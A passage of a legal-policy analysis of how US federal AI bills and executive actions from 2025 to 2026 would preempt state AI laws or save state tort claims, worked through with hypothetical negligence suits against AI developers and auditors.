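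The parents could still win, because the proviso only narrows an exception and does not itself preempt anything. The developer would also have to show that the three-year bar covers the claim. Self-harm falls within the mental health category, which helps the developer, but the bar covers only a "law or regulation", a phrase that did not include common law in *Sprietsma*. The bar also applies only to "new" obligations. The parents would argue that the duty of reasonable care is very old, and the developer would reply that no court had applied it to training a model before. If careless training had led a medical model to recommend a fatal dose, the claim would probably fall outside all four areas, and the proviso would not matter.

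Another provision, which has no proviso, helps the parents more directly. Under it, nothing in the Act affects a state's power to enforce "generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers". Negligence law does not target AI developers. The developer could argue that the specific proviso should prevail over this broader language, but that would be hard to reconcile with the draft's declared preference for tort law.

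The claim would therefore probably survive. Hyperdimensional also shows that Ball meant common law to apply to AI as it does to any other technology. But courts give little weight to a blog post by a bill's drafter, and the parents might litigate the point for years. Congress could avoid this by naming common law in the savings clause and exempting it from the proviso.

A company that offers a chatbot through its own website or app is a "deployer" under the draft, so the parents could also allege that it was careless to offer the product to minors without safeguards. They could not bring this claim against a developer that only trains a model and posts it for anyone to download.

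The draft's section on "material control" would matter most to such a developer. In any common-law suit over AI harm, the court "should consider" how the company distributed the model and whether anyone had material control, meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the specific context that caused the harm. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers usually has both, but a developer usually cannot change a copy that someone else has downloaded.

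Ball specified that this section creates no defense or presumption and does not change the burden of proof. It could still influence a negligent-training case because it directs attention to who controlled the system when the injury happened, while the parents' complaint is about choices the developer made months earlier. A judge who gave too much weight to control at the time of injury could excuse careless training because the developer had since given up control.

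### The executive order of December 2025

Congress had still not acted when President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Trump also told two advisers to prepare legislation preempting state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Their proposal was not to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on:

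- child safety
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
- other topics, to be determined later

This list does not include tort, consumer protection or civil rights law. The omission is weak evidence that Trump wanted to preempt those laws, because the instruction concerned only "State AI laws", and negligence law is not an AI law in any ordinary sense. But the order does not define "State AI laws", so it did not instruct the drafters to write a savings clause for general law.

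Trump separately directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". This instruction was broader because its wording is not limited to laws about AI. A lender might argue that it covers a general civil rights statute that forces the lender to change a model's scores. However, the order's own example is a Colorado statute written for AI, and an FTC policy statement does not have the force of a statute.

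### The White House framework of March 2026

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House recommended that Congress not preempt the states' traditional police powers to enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. Police powers are a state's broad authority to protect health, safety and welfare. The framework does not mention tort law, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery* later that spring supports reading such a phrase to include it, since the Court treated common-law duties as part of a state's authority over safety.

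The framework would preserve less state law on child safety than the executive order did. In the order, Trump told his advisers to spare state AI laws on child safety. The framework would spare the states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as a ban on child sexual abuse material that also covers AI-generated images. A statute requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal users would be safe under the order, but under the framework Congress could preempt it if it considered the statute's burdens "undue".

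The framework also proposed limits that could apply to general law. States would not be allowed to regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it, or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

If a criminal uses a voice-cloning model to impersonate a woman's grandson and steal her savings, she might sue the developer for releasing the model without basic checks. Negligence law sometimes holds a company responsible for failing to guard against a crime it should have foreseen, so her suit would rely on the kind of general law that the framework elsewhere calls on Congress to keep. Whether the suit would survive depends on the meaning of "penalize". She could still seek compensation if the word covers only fines and criminal punishment, but if a statute extended it to damages, developers would gain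 a partial immunity from tort law that toolmakers and landlords lack.

A good argument for that immunity is that a general-purpose model has countless users, and a developer liable for all their crimes might not release one at all. But liability under negligence law depends on whether the crime was foreseeable and whether reasonable precautions would have helped. The immunity would not cover a suit like *Garcia* anyway, because the complaint was about the chatbot's own words.

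The bar on regulating development raises the same problem as Ball's proviso, because a suit over negligent training applies general law to development. The framework does not resolve this problem, and Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) described it as a non-binding "wish list". Anyone turning the framework into a statute would have to define the boundary between regulating development and applying general law, as the sponsors of the Great American AI Act tried to do later in 2026.

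### Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the June 2025 compromise, wrote a bill that relied much less on preemption. Her office first summarized it in the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* in December 2025. That version would have preempted state rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas of people. The revised *Section-by-Section*, which accompanied a 291-page discussion draft in March 2026, no longer lists the provision on catastrophic risk.

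The March draft states that nothing in it preempts any "generally applicable law", such as "a body of common law or a scheme ...", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Blackburn's 2025 amendment with Ted Cruz also mentioned common law, but it required that a law avoid an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the quoted clause does not. A scheme of sectoral governance presumably means the rules for one industry, such as insurance or medicine. Naming such schemes helps because a company could otherwise argue that a rule for insurers alone is not generally applicable.

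The draft would also create federal liability. Chatbot developers would owe their users reasonable care in design, development and operation, and the FTC would set minimum safeguards. Another title would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people sue AI developers for negligence, breach of warranty and defective products. Covered harms include death, physical injury and psychological anguish. Under these provisions, a plaintiff like Garcia could have brought a federal claim as well as her Florida one.

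Senator Blackburn evidently did not think existing law was enough. Her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that almost every industry has a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's view that common law already provides accountability for AI. It also puts her at odds with the White House, which told Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

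New federal duties can create new grounds for conflict preemption, as happened with airbags in *Geier*. Blackburn's draft is fairly well protected against this. The savings clause in *Geier* provided only that complying with a federal standard did not exempt a company from liability, while hers provides that nothing in the bill preempts general law. If the FTC's safeguards are minimums, a jury that demands more of a developer does not contradict them. The remaining risk comes from individual titles that override state law where it "conflicts with" the federal provisions, because a court would have to decide whether those titles or the general savings clause prevails.

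The title on digital replicas would preempt state claims but has an exception for existing state laws, which would probably protect the ELVIS Act whether or not that act is generally applicable. Other titles expressly let states protect children more strictly. Barnes & Thornburg reported that many state laws on bias audits and transparency might survive under the general savings clause. A law written only for AI would fit that clause poorly but may survive without it, because a state law stays in force wherever no part of the bill preempts it. The firm warned clients not to assume they could end their state compliance programs, although Blackburn had promoted the bill as "one federal rulebook".

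## Bills that bar state rules on AI development but save common law, June to December 2026

The White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but keep general law, without defining the boundary between the two. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a boundary in a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In exchange, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and hire outside auditors.

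### What section 121 bars and keeps

For three years after enactment, section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Unlike the 2025 House text, the section requires a state law to meet only one of its exceptions. States could still enforce laws "of general applicability" and laws on a model's deployment or what happens afterwards. For tort law, the draft adds that nothing in the section "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State".

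"Development" means what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available for use, copying or combination with other software.

Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the developer of the new version. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to read its X-rays would be a developer, and a state rule written for that kind of fine-tuning would be preempted. The draft's federal duties would not apply to most companies that use AI, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advised, but section 121 covers state rules on every model, however small.

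Updates make it hard to separate development from deployment. If a company retrains its chatbot every month, a state could argue that the retraining takes place after deployment. The company would answer that each update is a new model still in development, and the draft's treatment of fine-tuning supports the company's view.

### A suit over negligent training

Suppose a company trains a home-repair assistant on unchecked forum posts. The assistant tells a homeowner that a live wire is safe to touch, and the shock permanently injures her. She sues for negligence and defective design, based entirely on what the company did before it released the model.

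The exception preserves her claim for damages, because damages for negligence are a common-law remedy. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists product liability claims among the remedies the draft would keep. She therefore does not need to show that section 121 does not cover her claim, though she could argue that the duty of reasonable care does not "specifically" regulate AI. The two sides could also dispute whether tort law is a "law or regulation", as they could under Ball's draft, but she does not need to win that argument either.

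The company might still argue that a negligent-training claim is too new to be an "existing" remedy, but negligence is a very old remedy, even when applied to new facts. Some states have also moved product liability law into statutes, and if the homeowner had died, her family would probably have sued under a wrongful-death statute. Claims under these statutes are not purely common law, but the exception for general law should cover them because the statutes apply to every kind of product or death.

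If her state passed a statute requiring AI developers to use reasonable care in choosing and checking training data, section 121 would probably displace it. The statute would require the same conduct as negligence law, but it would specifically regulate development. The deployment exception would not save the statute, because the duty applies before release.

Section 121 preserves the standards that juries apply and displaces those that legislatures enact, the opposite of Justice Scalia's preference in *Riegel*. One argument for this approach is that companies are already subject to negligence law in every state, while legislatures could write 50 different sets of rules for training a model. The drawback is that negligence law usually applies only after someone is hurt, and developers learn what it requires one verdict at a time.

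### How federal audits could threaten a saved claim

Section 112 of the draft would direct the Commerce Department to license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. They would judge whether a large developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer that passed could invoke conflict preemption, as Honda did in *Geier*, and argue that a jury may not find fault with precautions that a federally licensed auditor accepted.

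The savings clause only partly protects against this argument because it begins "Nothing in this section", which means it limits what section 121 preempts, while the audits are in section 112. The savings clause in Senator Blackburn's draft avoids this problem by covering her whole bill. Obernolte and Trahan could have done the same by writing "Nothing in this Act".

A clause that saves common law might not preserve every common-law claim. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 provided that nothing in it would "abridge or alter" existing common-law remedies. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Abilene Cotton Oil* (1907), the Supreme Court still ruled against a shipper who had sued over an unreasonable freight rate, because such suits would have undone the federal system for reviewing rates.

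The homeowner would probably defeat a conflict defense anyway, because the auditors assess catastrophic risks and would have had no reason to examine advice about household wiring. The defense would be stronger if the model had helped a hacker black out a region and dozens of people had died. But an auditor's approval would not have barred the developer from taking further precautions, so, like the drug company in *Wyeth*, it could have satisfied both the auditor and the jury. The developer's best evidence would be the finding in section 121 that AI development requires "uniform Federal oversight".

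### The auditor's immunity

People injured in such a blackout could sue the developer but usually not the auditor. Section 112 makes a licensed auditor immune under federal and state law from "all claims for loss" resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it audited. The common-law exception does not restore those claims because it limits only section 121.

The draft allows only one kind of suit against an auditor, a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case, and gets no access to the auditor's records until the auditor has had a chance to seek dismissal. An auditor that followed the Act and the government's guidance has not committed willful misconduct as a matter of law. The drafters copied the definition of willful misconduct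 from a federal statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. They kept the statute's term "covered countermeasure", so a complaint against an AI auditor would have to describe misconduct relating to one.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office describes the immunity as covering claims of loss from any model the auditor has audited. The bill text is narrower and would not protect an auditor in the homeowner's case, though she would struggle to show that the auditor owed her any duty.

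Few firms could insure themselves against a disaster costing billions of dollars, so without immunity there might be no auditors to hire. But immunity also removes a reason for care where the draft most needs careful work. Bullock warned that auditors paid by AI companies will tend to compete by being undemanding, and he hoped that federal licensing would prevent this. With immunity, auditors would have little reason to be strict other than the threat of losing their license. Victims could also collect less, because in some states a jury can assign part of the fault to someone the plaintiff cannot sue, and the developer then pays only its own share.

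### How far "specifically regulating" reaches

A few commentators argued that section 121 would displace only three state laws on catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's own office listed more laws, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

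Bullock read the clause more broadly still. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considered it narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording in the federal anti-spam law, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The Court held that California's ban on selling certain meat functioned as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate.

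On this reading section 121 would almost certainly displace these measures, at least in part:

- Texas's AI statute, which among other things forbids developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material
- Colorado's SB 189, the replacement for its contested law on algorithmic bias
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

Bullock was less sure about state chatbot laws that protect children, such as Idaho's. They place duties on the company operating the chatbot, but he thought the company might realistically be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. The classification could depend on whether a filter on the finished product can catch dangerous replies. If it can, the law regulates deployment, but if only retraining works, the developer can argue that the law regulates development.

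The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft far narrower than the 2025 moratorium but identified the same difficulty. Many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers, or require risk assessments before the release of systems that employers will later use. A court might have to strike down part of such a law and keep the rest.

Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, said the discussion draft preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft*, 2026). But Section 121 had no exception for child safety, so whether a state chatbot law survived would have depended on the disputed line between development and deployment.

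The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described resistance among progressives in Trahan's home state, and House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought that complaint misguided, because nobody had introduced a better federal framework for the most advanced models. He still judged the draft harmful on balance, because it would block state laws through 2029, when more capable models may make stronger laws necessary. He would have accepted preemption limited to the state laws that Congress was replacing.

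### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced a bill close to that trade, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the general bar on regulating development. Instead, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure to the public or the government, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and closely related laws.

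The bill spares these kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws and other requirements that "do not target artificial intelligence developers"
- rules on the use or deployment of AI, unless they impose duties on developers in training, evaluating or releasing models
- laws specifically protecting minors from harms arising from the use of AI
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI

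Much of this wording follows Dean Ball's 2025 draft, and like Ball's savings clause, it does not mention common law. The homeowner's suit would still survive, because checking training data is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. A state statute imposing the same duty of care on AI developers would also avoid express preemption, so the bill leaves state legislatures much more room than the June draft did.

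A failure-to-warn claim is less secure against preemption. Survivors of the blackout might allege that the developer should have warned the public about its model's hacking ability. The bill preempts any law, regulation or "other requirement" on disclosure to any "person" about a model's capabilities where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. The developer would cite *Monsanto*, decided a month before the bill appeared, to argue that a jury's demand for a warning is such a requirement.

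The survivors can point out that the duty to warn is not new, that it applies to every manufacturer, and that the bill exempts generally applicable requirements. They would probably win, but the sponsors could have spared them the litigation by keeping the June sentence on common-law remedies.

The bill also keeps auditors' immunity and defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the federal system should do this weighing, and that a jury facing the victims would weigh differently. The savings clause does not rule out that argument, because it again begins "Nothing in this section" and so limits only that section.

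The bill requires published safety plans only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, but its bar on state rules protects developers of any size. A state therefore could not demand a catastrophic-risk plan from a company too small for the federal rule. Unlike section 121, the preemption section has no expiry date.

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor.

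### A federal floor and the next Congress

In November Trahan revised her approach to make the federal rules a floor, so that states could set stricter ones. When Congress forbids stricter state rules, a savings clause must identify every kind of law that survives, and courts must decide what "generally applicable" means. Under a floor, stricter state law needs no exception to stay in force, so a judge would not need to decide whether SB 53 or a negligence verdict counts as general law.

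The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while the New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

A floor does not remove every conflict. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets developers redact published reports to protect trade secrets or national security. If a state required the full text, a developer could cite *Geier* and argue that Congress deliberately allowed the redactions. The savings clause would still need to provide that stricter state duties, including those a jury enforces, do not conflict with the Act. A floor also would not revive claims against auditors while their immunity remained.

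An October draft from House Democrats would go beyond preserving state suits by making it easier to sue developers. A savings clause cannot make suing easier because it preserves state law along with its existing obstacles. A homeowner suing a developer, for example, would still have to prove what went wrong during training inside the company.

Senate talks have turned to a federal duty of care that would override state laws. If the override included common law, the homeowner's rights would depend on who could enforce the federal duty. A statute that let her sue might leave her about as well off as before. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty, the developer would still owe it to her, but she could not collect damages for its breach. A clause preserving "generally applicable" law might not prevent this, since senators could describe the federal duty as a replacement for the state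 one.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and Democratic committee chairs would decide which version to take up. That favors a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. But President Trump, who has said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", could veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The pro-business legal foundation WLF (2026) predicted in June that preempting state AI laws would require bipartisan compromise.

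Obernolte and Trahan agreed in June to keep product liability suits, so tort law may be easier to preserve in a compromise than state AI statutes. A federal duty of care that displaced state negligence law would reopen that agreement.
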